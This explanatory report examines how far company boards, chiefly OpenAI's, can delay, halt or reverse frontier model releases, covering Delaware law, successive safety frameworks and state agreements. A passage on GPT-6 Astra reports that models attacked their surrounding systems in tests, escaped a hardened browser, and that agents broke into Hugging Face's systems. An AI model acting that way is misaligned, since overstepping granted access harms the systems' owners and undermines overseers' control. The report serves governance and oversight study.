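# Board vetoes over frontier AI releases: when directors can overrule a company's leadership

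## Who decides on a model release and what a board can do about it

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at least as capable as the best existing ones. Companies that build these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test each new one for dangerous abilities and then decide whether to release it to people outside the company. The chief executive or a delegate usually makes that decision. A board veto is any power the company's directors have to stop or delay a release that the chief executive has approved.

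### What counts as a release

A release makes a model available to people outside the company that built it, whether to a dozen testers or to everyone. Use by the company's own staff is internal deployment, which can begin well before a release and continue even if none follows. A board's power over releases does not automatically cover internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats the two as separate stages with separate protections. During internal use, the company tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Once outsiders have access, the company adds defences against misuse at scale.

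How far a company can reverse a release depends on the form the release takes. Under limited access, the company admits chosen testers or customers, often after identity checks, and runs the model on its own servers, so it can close their accounts within hours. Under general availability, anyone who signs up can use the model, through an app or an interface that other firms' software can call. The company can still switch the model off, but by then customers will have built products on it, and users will keep whatever they have already obtained from it, such as working malicious code.

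A board that can act only after a release can still withdraw a hosted model, but it cannot recall published weights. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who downloads them can run, copy and alter the model on private hardware and remove its safeguards. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists among the field's main governance problems that developers struggle to stop a deployed model from causing harm and that models can spread rapidly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), publishing the weights of a model already in use can count as a new deployment that needs a fresh review.

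### The people

Leadership means the chief executive and the executives who act for him or her, who together run the company from day to day. The board of directors appoints the chief executive, oversees the company's direction and answers to whoever elects it, usually the shareholders. The chief executive often sits on the board too, and so helps judge his or her own decisions. This is one reason to have independent directors, who are neither employees nor managers and have no tie that would compromise their judgment. A board can also delegate a subject to a committee, a smaller group of directors with more time for it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee oversees safety.

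OpenAI has two boards. One governs OpenAI Group, which holds the business and is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The other governs the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent that controls OpenAI Group. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board. A claim that "the board" can stop a release at OpenAI is ambiguous unless it specifies which board.

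### From test results to a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding what to do about the results. It works mainly through capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stated safeguards. OpenAI sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. For instance, a model reaches High in the first area when it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse in place before release. A model reaches Critical when it poses a qualitatively new kind of danger, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path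 to Astra* placed a model at Critical for cybersecurity, the company's first model at that level in any area.

OpenAI's release process starts with automated tests, whose results staff compile in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from several departments, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to draw out a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes better ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, receives the recommendation, decides whether to release the model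 and may accept whatever risk remains. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the process and demand reports, and the board may then reverse the decision or order a different course.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot block anything. Leadership appoints its members and chair, and may decide without it. The group reports to leadership, so the process starts with advice to the people whose decision the board might want to overturn. Schuett instead recommends an internal audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board.

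Applying release thresholds also requires judgment. OpenAI says that determining whether a model has crossed one takes a holistic judgment of all the evidence, and someone must also judge whether the safeguards suffice. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Someone still has to decide whether a particular model exceeds them, and if a board disagrees with its chief executive, it will most likely be about that decision. The rules are also changing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

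### The authority a board starts with

OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the law gives directors far more than a veto. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, directors manage the corporation's business and affairs or direct others who do, unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141* describes this as plenary power. Releasing a model is a business decision, so the board has the authority to make it even without a safety framework.

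Directors who meet a few times a year must delegate most business decisions. *The Delaware Way*, a plain-language guide from Delaware Corporate Law, lists long-term strategy and the hiring and firing of executives as decisions for the board, and accepts that directors must also rely on subordinates. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care whether they decide or delegate. The board may instead give its authority over a subject to a committee, which can have a single member. For companies formed since July 1996, the Delaware Code places few limits on these committees, chiefly on changing the bylaws and on matters that need a shareholder vote, and it does not bar them from deciding on product releases.

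A board veto within a single company gives the directors no new authority. It is part of their original authority, which they kept when they delegated the rest or wrote down so that everyone would know about it. Even without a written veto, a board can in principle stop any release if it hears about the release in time. Writing the veto down still matters because a written rule can require leadership to come to the board before acting, specify which committee decides, and guarantee that the committee gets the test results. If the rule is in the charter or in an agreement with a regulator, a later board cannot quietly drop it.

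A parent company's directors do not run its subsidiary, because Section 141(a) places each corporation's business under that corporation's own board. They ordinarily influence the subsidiary by using the parent's shareholder votes to elect its directors and, usually, to remove them. If a committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release by the public benefit corporation, that power needs a basis other than the default rule, such as the subsidiary's charter or a binding agreement. Not For Private Gain (2026), which calls OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public, says the committee "supposedly" has an effective approval right over the corporation's actions, including model releases.

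### Five powers and one invented model

People use "veto" for several different powers. The most direct is an approval right, under which nothing goes ahead until the holder agrees. Under a reversal right, leadership's decision stands unless the holder overturns it. OpenAI's framework gave the board a reversal right from the start. OpenAI (2023) made leadership the default decision-maker, let the board overrule it, and provided for a monthly report to the directors.

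A power to delay lets directors hold back a release until leadership has met stated conditions. OpenAI (2025) described its committee as having this power, with authority to "delay a release until safety concerns are resolved". Policy approval is less direct: directors vote on the safety framework and leave others to apply it to each model. OpenAI's arrangement is weaker, because leadership decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework, and the company presents material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework to the committee "for oversight", with no stated need for its consent. The least direct power is dismissing the chief executive, which boards can generally do regardless of what their safety framework contains.

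Suppose Calder, a Delaware company with a five-member board that includes its chief executive, has a new model called Heron. Calder's safety group finds that Heron has crossed a threshold in biology and recommends releasing it with filters that block dangerous requests. The chief executive agrees on 2 March. Calder plans to give 200 vetted customers access on 5 March, open Heron to the public on 16 March, and publish the weights on 6 April. Three directors suspect that determined users will get round the filters.

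| Power | Who must act | By when | If the board says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval right | Leadership must ask, and the board must vote yes | Before 5 March | Heron stays inside the company |
| Reversal right | Directors must meet and vote to overturn the decision | Before 5 March to prevent all access; before 6 April to keep the weights private | All three steps go ahead |
| Power to delay | Directors must vote for a hold and state conditions; leadership must then meet them | The same dates for imposing the hold | With no hold, all three steps go ahead; once a hold exists, silence normally prolongs it |
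| Approval of the policy | Directors must already have voted on the rules | Before 2 March, in practice months before | Leadership applies the existing rules and releases Heron if it finds them satisfied |
| Dismissal of the chief executive | Directors must vote for removal, and a successor must cancel the release | Early enough for the successor to act before 5 March | The chief executive stays and all three steps go ahead |

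If directors are too busy, unsure or divided to act, Heron stays unreleased when the board has an approval right but is released when it has only a reversal right. A Calder board that had delegated releases and written no rule about them could still overturn the decision, impose a hold or dismiss the chief executive, but it would have no assurance that management would delay Heron's release until it acted.

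Delaware's voting rules widen the gap. Under the Delaware Code's default rules, a majority of the directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so three of Calder's directors can hold a meeting and two of them can carry a vote. They may meet by telephone. The board can act without a meeting only if every member consents in writing, and the chief executive is very unlikely to sign a reversal of his or her own decision. The three doubters therefore have to convene a meeting within three days. Under an approval right, the same rule works in their favour, because any one of them can refuse to sign an approval and force leadership to put Heron to a meeting, where the doubters have the votes.

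A reversal is also less useful the later it comes. On 10 March the board would have to cut off two hundred customers, and on 20 March it would have to withdraw a public product. After 6 April the directors can take Heron off Calder's own servers, but all downloaded copies will keep working.

The value of a hold depends on who decides when it ends. If the three directors demand a month of outside attacks on the filters and judge the results themselves, their hold works from then on like an approval right. If the chief executive can certify that the filters passed, the directors have only delayed the release by a month. OpenAI's short description of its committee's power to delay does not specify who decides when a delay ends.

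How much control a board gains by approving a release policy depends on the policy's wording. Suppose that in January Calder's board had adopted a rule that no model above the biology threshold could be released until outside testers had spent thirty days trying and failing to break its filters. The chief executive could not then have approved Heron on 2 March without breaking the rule, and the directors would not have needed to meet. If the rule had required only "sufficient" safeguards, the chief executive could have judged Heron's safeguards sufficient, and the January vote would have given the directors almost no control over its release.

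Dismissing the chief executive does not by itself stop Heron's release. If the directors remove the chief executive on 4 March, the release stays on schedule until someone with the authority to cancel it does so, and the successor may think the filters are adequate. The power works mainly as a threat, since a chief executive who expects to lose the job over Heron may hold it back without being told to. If the directors carry out the threat, the company loses its chief executive over a disagreement about a single model, so dismissal is poorly suited to the ordinary case in which directors want another month of testing.

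## How OpenAI's board came to hold the power to halt a release

OpenAI's directors gained a right to reverse leadership's decisions in December 2023. By October 2025, a committee of the nonprofit's board could halt a release, and two state attorneys general had documented that power. The wording changed at each step, and no later text expressly cancels an earlier one. OpenAI has not published the two documents that probably define the power most precisely, so readers have to compare the public ones to work out what the board can do today.

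### December 2023: leadership decides, the board may reverse

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) made the chief executive, or someone he designated, the default decision-maker on everything the framework covered. The board could review those decisions and, "where necessary", "reverse a decision and/or mandate a revised course of action". Directors could therefore block a release or order changes to the plan, such as another month of tests or a smaller group of users.

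The board's right to overrule leadership extended beyond releases to risk scores, outside audits and changes to the framework itself. In each case, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, leadership decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The board could therefore undo a loosening of the rules, but only after leadership had adopted it.

Business Insider reported at the time that OpenAI had given its board "veto powers", and that the board, not chief executive Sam Altman, would have final authority. OpenAI's statement, quoted in the article, calls leadership the decision-maker. Both descriptions are defensible, because leadership makes the decisions and the board can reverse any of them. But OpenAI's worked examples suggest that it expected the board not to intervene. In one, a newly trained model reaches High risk for persuasion. In the other, a future model is forecast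 to reach Critical risk for cybersecurity within six months. In both, the Safety Advisory Group proposes safeguards, leadership accepts them, and the board neither votes nor overrules the decision.

The 2023 framework gave directors a clear rule for checking a release decision. OpenAI rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after safeguards, and allowed a release only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower. A director who saw that a model about to be released was still rated "high" after safeguards would have known that leadership was about to break the company's own rule.

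### May 2024: a committee that could only advise

On 28 May 2024, shortly after OpenAI began training a new frontier model, its board formed the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI (2024) said the committee would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions, starting with a 90-day review of the company's processes. Its members were four directors (Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman) and five senior employees, including the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the heads of preparedness and security. Counting Altman, six of the nine members worked for the company whose safety decisions they were reviewing. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the board and the committee in June.

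This committee had none of the five powers. The full board could still reverse leadership's decisions, a right it had held since December. It gained only advice in May, some of it from the executive whose decisions it might want to reverse.

### September 2024: an independent committee that may delay

After its review, the committee recommended independent oversight, which meant replacing most of its members. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) named four members: Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who stayed on. Altman was no longer on the committee (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*), and Taylor and the five employees were not on the new list either.

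OpenAI wrote that the committee would, "along with the full board", oversee launches, with "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". This is a power to delay, in the terms used here. It is unclear whether the committee could impose a delay alone or needed the full board, whose members included Altman. In February 2025, when reporting on its voluntary commitments before the Paris AI summit, OpenAI described the power as the committee's, which suggests but does not prove that the committee could act alone.

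A delay also implies an eventual release. If the directors had concluded that no available safeguard would make a model safe, they would have had to delay the release indefinitely or use the full board's right to reverse decisions.

The same announcement said that OpenAI planned an integrated safety and security framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. If the criteria were tight enough, this power to approve policy could have given directors more control than a power to delay releases, because leadership could not have loosened the criteria by itself. OpenAI did not call this document the Preparedness Framework and may have meant a different one. The version of the Preparedness Framework that it published seven months later gives the committee no say over the framework's contents.

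### April 2025: the same right, with less information

In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI kept the sentence about reversing a decision or mandating a revised course almost word for word. It changed the surrounding rules a good deal, mostly in what the directors receive without asking.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership's role | "Default decision-maker on all decisions" | Makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept remaining risk |
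| Regular reports | Monthly, to the Safety Advisory Group, leadership and the board | None mentioned |
| The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations | Go to leadership, with a copy to the board | Go to leadership |
| Other documents | Reach the board without its asking; it can also require reports | The committee can require reports |
| Choice of the group's members | Leadership appoints them in consultation with the board | Leadership appoints them |
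| Outside checks on tests | The board can request an independent audit | OpenAI arranges outside testing if it judges that a release warrants it |
| Review and reversal | The board does both | The committee reviews decisions; the board may reverse them |

The committee can still demand any report it knows to ask for, but version 2 no longer provides for automatic reports, which help most with problems that directors have not yet heard about. OpenAI's list of the changes in version 2 has twelve entries, and the one on governance does not mention the board. The loss may be smaller in practice than it looks in the table. In September 2024 OpenAI promised that leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for major releases and that the committee would keep receiving regular technical reports, and version 2 does not withdraw either promise. Still, the monthly report came from the team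 that ran the tests, whereas leadership chooses what goes into its own briefing.

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the board's Safety and Security Committee review leadership's decisions and lets the full board reverse them, but it omits the committee's power to delay a release. That power appears in the September 2024 announcement, so the two documents have to be read together.

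The rule that leadership applies to a release also became harder to check. Instead of a rating of medium or lower, OpenAI now requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It may also adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. The conditions do not include the board's consent. Under version 2, a director who doubts a release has to dispute the chief executive's judgment that the safeguards are sufficient, which is harder than pointing to a rating.

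### October 2025: a power to halt, on record with two states

OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business brought in the attorneys general of California, who supervises charities there, and of Delaware, who represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The first version would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. After both offices objected, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, includes the release terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also lists them among the commitments Delaware obtained before issuing its statement of no objection.

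Under both, the Safety and Security Committee can demand further safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model stays within the risk thresholds. If every test puts a model below High, the Safety Advisory Group recommends release and leadership agrees, the committee can still stop the model because it distrusts the tests or worries about a danger the framework does not track. It does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. It can also ask for something short of a halt, such as a narrower release or stronger filters.

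California and OpenAI recorded the power to halt a release as one that the committee "has and will continue to have". In its 2024 announcements, however, OpenAI mentioned only delaying releases, and the decision rules in its Preparedness Framework give the power to reverse decisions to the full board. Either the board had privately granted the committee more power than OpenAI announced, or the parties took "delay" to include an indefinite delay.

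A power to halt works much like a reversal right, except that the committee can use it before leadership decides. If the committee attaches conditions, it is exercising a power to delay. Either way, the release goes ahead unless the committee acts.

The California memorandum also commits the nonprofit and the company to sign a contract giving the committee a stronger power, "an effective approval right" over the company's "actions relating to safety and security as described above". If that right covers each release, the company can't release a model until the committee approves it, and OpenAI's directors hold the strongest of the five powers.

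The approval right may not cover each release. "As described above" refers to the committee's oversight of safety and security "processes and practices" in model development and deployment. On that reading, the committee approves the procedures and leadership still approves the models. "Effective" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the right has real force, or only that the committee, because it can halt any release, in effect approves whatever it lets through. In the second case, the contract adds little to the power to halt. The memorandum calls the right "consistent with current practice", but OpenAI's public accounts of that practice describe briefings, reviews and a power to delay, not a requirement that leadership wait for the committee's approval.

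Two other details make the broad reading less certain. The memorandum lists six matters that require the nonprofit's prior written approval, including a change of mission and a sale of material assets, but releasing a model is not among them. Delaware's announcement repeats the power to halt nearly word for word but mentions no approval right or contract. The narrow reading is also doubtful, because it would be odd to describe a right that covered only procedures as approval over the company's "actions". On the published wording alone, the power to halt is well established, but the approval right is only promised and its scope is uncertain.

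The reorganisation also gave the nonprofit's full board an indirect form of the fifth power, dismissal. That board appoints and can remove the company's directors, so it could replace them with people willing to dismiss the chief executive. The company's directors must consider only the mission when they decide safety and security questions.

OpenAI must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period. It requires 21 days' written notice for four other changes, such as a change of control or of the company's mission. Delaware's announcement refers more generally to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

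### The committee's members and its chair's access

The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, so Kolter, unlike the directors who serve on both, serves only on the nonprofit's. He still has full rights to observe every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives all the information the company's board regularly gets, plus anything else it gets about AI safety and security.

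This clause therefore entitles Kolter to no more than the company's directors receive. If leadership never tells them about a worrying test, he has no right as an observer to learn about it, although the committee can still demand that information under the Preparedness Framework. The memorandum gives these rights only to the chair.

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. He would also be a non-voting observer on the company's board, making him the second committee member to attend its meetings. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He has also evaluated frontier models for the US government at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he is a senior technical adviser. According to a note in the announcement, he will recuse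 himself "as a Senior Technical Advisor" from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. This recusal applies to his government post, and the announcement places no limit on his work for the committee.

Both states also wanted at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, to be off the company's board within a year of the reorganisation. Christiano's appointment seems to fulfil that commitment, because a non-voting observer is not a director and the Foundation named him several weeks before the deadline.

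OpenAI last published a full list of members in September 2024. If Kolter, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman all still serve, Christiano is the fifth.

### A release under the present rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, and agents used only inside the company if they substantially extend what AI can do. It also covers a change to an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, if the change makes the earlier safety reports out of date. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group decides. If the group leaves a model out, the committee has no report under the framework to ask about.

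Staff then test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the best tools and settings available, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI sets a score in advance for each automated test, and a model that meets it may have reached a threshold. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out.

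One example of this evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model it placed at Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI reported that Astra got a perfect score on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. The company worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new set from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. While working through them, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

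The Safety Advisory Group must then judge the safeguards against malicious users and against the model acting on its own. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. To test the second risk, OpenAI set very hard tasks and watched whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of completing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours adding safeguards over advising against release.

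Leadership then makes what the framework calls the "go/no-go" decision. For Astra, OpenAI announced that "we believe" the safeguards were sufficient for release under the framework. The announcement does not attribute that belief to the Safety Advisory Group, Altman or the committee, and does not mention the board.

The committee's place in this sequence is the least clear part. Leadership briefs the committee on tests for major releases, and the committee can require reports and halt the release. No published rule requires leadership to wait for the committee before releasing a model. In September 2024 OpenAI reported that the committee had reviewed the safety results for its o1 model, but did not say whether the review took place before the first version was released.

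According to the latest public description, from 18 November 2026, OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before outsiders get access. OpenAI adds that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the committee, so it is still unclear how many of them the committee sees.

According to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the board of the company's Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees serious risks for the purposes of EU rules. The framework does not expressly give that board the power to stop a release.

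### What OpenAI has not published

The committee's authority rests on a unanimous written consent that the nonprofit's directors signed on 15 September 2024, the day before OpenAI announced the independent committee. Altman was a director, so he presumably signed it too. The California memorandum quotes one phrase from the consent, about overseeing and reviewing safety processes. The rest is not public and may be the source of the word "halt".

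The contract that is supposed to contain the approval right is also not public. OpenAI promised to promptly give California's attorney general the contract and any material amendment, so at least one public office should be able to tell whether the right covers individual releases. The memorandum does not require that office to publish its copy.

The voting rules could matter as much as either document. If a five-member committee follows Delaware's default majority rule for boards, as few as two members could stop a release. A unanimity rule would let any one member prevent a halt if the committee must vote to stop a release, or block the release if the committee must approve it first. It is also unknown whether the full board can overturn the committee's decision.

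OpenAI has not published how long before a launch leadership must brief the committee, how long the committee has to respond, or whether the launch waits if the committee asks for more time. Because the committee has only the power to halt a launch, a briefing the day before would leave its members a few hours to read the evidence, meet and vote.

The committee's recorded power is to halt a "release", but a model can do harm while only the company has access to it. The committee can also require "mitigation measures" and oversees model development, so it could perhaps restrict internal use on that basis. No public text states that it can stop internal use altogether.

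### Since the promise of new rules in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, and early evidence then suggested that Astra might be at the Critical level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that a rewrite was already in progress. OpenAI's post sets out new requirements for monitoring, alignment and security but does not mention the board or its committee.

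OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by 18 November. On 29 October it updated a different document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported.

In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update it again before any model reached Critical, and that it would halt further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards to a Critical standard. Instead, Astra reached Critical before that update, and OpenAI judged it fit for release under the existing framework. By then the company had paused some of Astra's training and described new safeguards at length in blog posts, and it may regard those descriptions as the missing standard. But the framework itself still has no Critical standard against which a director could check the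 decision.

The public record shows no change in the committee's role either. In May 2026 the Frontier Governance Framework still referred readers to the April 2025 decision rules, and OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The November post again describes the committee as overseeing safety decisions. The only confirmed change is Christiano's appointment to the committee.

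The staff who supply the board's evidence may also have changed. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which wrote the monthly report to the board under the 2023 rules. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

Leadership will have approved the new framework when it appears, because version 2 lets leadership make changes that stand unless the board reverses them. Leadership could use the rewrite to restore the reports that directors lost in 2025, or to reduce the directors' role further. It could not use the rewrite to remove the board's power to halt a release, because OpenAI has also promised California that the board will have that power. The promise is in a memorandum that neither side can end without the other's written consent.

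## The case for giving the board the final say

Supporters of a board veto argue mainly that executives have a conflict of interest. Executives gain when a model is released on time, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither work for the company nor own its shares. Directors without an operating role gain less from a release, so supporters want them to be able to block it.

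### The view as its holders put it

Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, consider safe releases part of OpenAI's duty to the public as a charity. In 2025 they wrote to its board that safe deployment is "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it, according to MLex. WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* reported that they were concerned about ChatGPT, especially its effects on children and teenagers. When Jennings cleared the reorganisation that October, she said one aim was to keep the company's "pecuniary interests" from diluting the safety mission. The Delaware Department of Justice called the Safety and Security Committee "a critical decision maker".

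OpenAI accepted the same reasoning in its memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025). It promised that most of the company's directors would be independent, to ensure "strong, objective oversight". The committee's members, too, must consider only the mission on safety questions. People who sit on both of OpenAI's boards must take yearly training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers on their duties to the mission.

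Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, told O'Brien (2025) in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". On this modest account of its power, a refusal is mostly a way to get a model fixed. Kolter thinks many concerns could justify one, from help with biological weapons to a chatbot's effects on its users' mental health.

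Outside observers see promise in the arrangement but disagree about how much. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told LAist that the deal calls for a "pretty active role" for the committee. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. He added that the commitments might have no practical effect.

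### Who gains from a release and who bears the harm

The argument does not assume that executives are dishonest. Schuett points out that the people who test a model during training are often the people who build it, and that they have strong incentives to release it quickly. They may play down a worrying result without noticing. Safety frameworks give staff and executives another strong reason to find the safeguards adequate, because finding them inadequate can oblige the company to pause, which would be extremely costly.

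Suppose that Calder, the invented company from earlier, would earn $400 million by releasing its model Heron, but the release would carry a 1 per cent chance of doing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so the release does more harm than good unless users gain at least $600 million beyond what they pay. But Calder is worth $10 billion and cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. A chief executive who looks only at the company's finances will see an expected gain of $300 million and approve the release.

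A director who looked only at Calder's finances would approve it too. Independence from management removes the incentive of a bonus or a growth target, but it does not make directors consider harm to outsiders. They need a duty that extends beyond the shareholders. The argument therefore depends as much on the rule that OpenAI's directors consider only the mission on safety questions as it does on their independence. Without that rule, the board would mostly block releases that are bad for the company, which a competent chief executive already wants to avoid.

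Directors also risk less personally than a chief executive does when they refuse a release. Investors and colleagues judge a chief executive on growth, so a late model counts against him or her immediately. Kolter has a full career at Carnegie Mellon and no product deadlines to meet. Directors can still lose their seats over an unpopular decision, as several did after November 2023.

### A refusal needs an owner

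OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend more testing, staff can object, and outside testers can report alarming results, but none of them can block a release. If nobody has both the job and the authority to refuse, each person with doubts can reasonably expect someone else to act. If a board committee has that power, staff know where to take an objection, and everyone can see afterwards who could have blocked the release but didn't.

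The California memorandum names Kolter as chair of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, but it does less to ensure that he can be questioned. OpenAI agreed to make members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee available to California's attorney general twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. It made no such promise for Kolter's committee, although the attorney general could still ask to see its members.

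### What a second decision is worth

A small model with invented numbers shows how much a board could add. Let *m* be the chance that leadership clears a dangerous model. Let *b* be the chance that the board misses the danger in a model that leadership has wrongly cleared, and *s* the chance that a refusal holds once the board has made it. The board stops such a model only if it sees the danger and its refusal holds, which has probability (1 − *b*)*s*. The dangerous model therefore gets out with probability

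*m*(1 − (1 − *b*)*s*).

Suppose leadership wrongly clears 10 per cent of dangerous models, so *m* = 0.10. Out of 1,000 dangerous models, it would clear 100, and the table shows what happens to those 100.

| Board | *b* | *s* | Stopped, out of 100 wrongly cleared | Share of all dangerous models released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | – | – | 0 | 10% |
| Well informed, and its refusals hold | 0.40 | 1 | 60 | 4% |
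| Well informed, but half its refusals collapse | 0.40 | 0.5 | 30 | 7% |
| Poorly informed, though its refusals hold | 0.90 | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Because the model multiplies the two chances, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. A board that sees the danger six times in ten, but whose refusals hold only one time in six, stops no more models than the poorly informed board in the last row. If the board only has the power to halt a release, *b* must also include every case in which directors have doubts but don't meet and vote in time.

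The most important assumption is about *b*, the share of the models leadership got wrong that the board also misses. Directors who would spot 60 per cent of dangers on their own may spot far fewer after reading the report that misled the chief executive. How many they spot depends on why leadership went wrong. Suppose that in 50 of the 100 cases leadership knew about the risk and accepted it for commercial reasons, and in the other 50 the tests failed to reveal it. Directors with the same report might stop 45 of the first 50 but only 5 of the second. Then *b* is 0.50, and 5 per cent of dangerous models are released. So a veto can help a lot with a conflict of interest even if directors know only what leadership knows, but it does little about bad tests unless directors also get better evidence.

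A board will also hold back some safe models. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 50 are dangerous. Leadership clears 5 of the dangerous ones and all 950 safe ones. A board with *b* = 0.40 whose refusals always hold stops 3 of the 5. If it also wrongly refuses 6 per cent of the safe models, it holds back 57 of them, or 19 for every dangerous model it stops. If a dangerous release does $20 billion of damage on average, the veto is worth having as long as a wrongful refusal costs less than about $1 billion, counting users' losses as well as the company's lost revenue.

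With *b* = 0.90, the board stops one dangerous model for every 114 safe ones it holds, and the most a wrongful refusal can cost falls to about $175 million. A poorly informed board that refuses safe models as often as a well-informed one therefore does harm as well as failing to help. Weak refusals do not change these ratios if the board gives in to pressure equally often for safe and dangerous models. The cost of a mistake also depends on how long the refusal lasts. A month's delay for more tests costs much less than a cancelled product, which favours the kind of refusal Kolter describes.

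### Whether a second check makes the first one careless

The model holds *m* fixed, but leadership may be less careful if it knows the board will also review a release. An executive who would have ordered another month of tests might instead leave the decision on a doubtful AI model to the directors. With the well-informed board whose refusals hold, leadership's error rate would have to rise from 10 to 25 per cent to cancel the veto's benefit. If half the refusals did not hold, a rise to about 14 per cent would be enough, and with the poorly informed board, about 11 per cent. A weak board's veto could therefore make matters worse even if it made leadership only slightly less careful.

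Banks offer some reason to take this seriously. Snyder (2021), the editor of the trade magazine Bank Director, warned that handing risk to a separate committee may leave the rest of a bank's board less informed but more confident, and so lead the bank to take more risk. Balasubramanyan, who studied banks after US law began requiring many of them to set up risk committees, similarly suggested in an account from Case Western Reserve University that some banks may have found they had been taking too little risk, and that the new oversight may have made them confident enough to take more. Both explanations are possible, but neither source measured whether executives became less careful.

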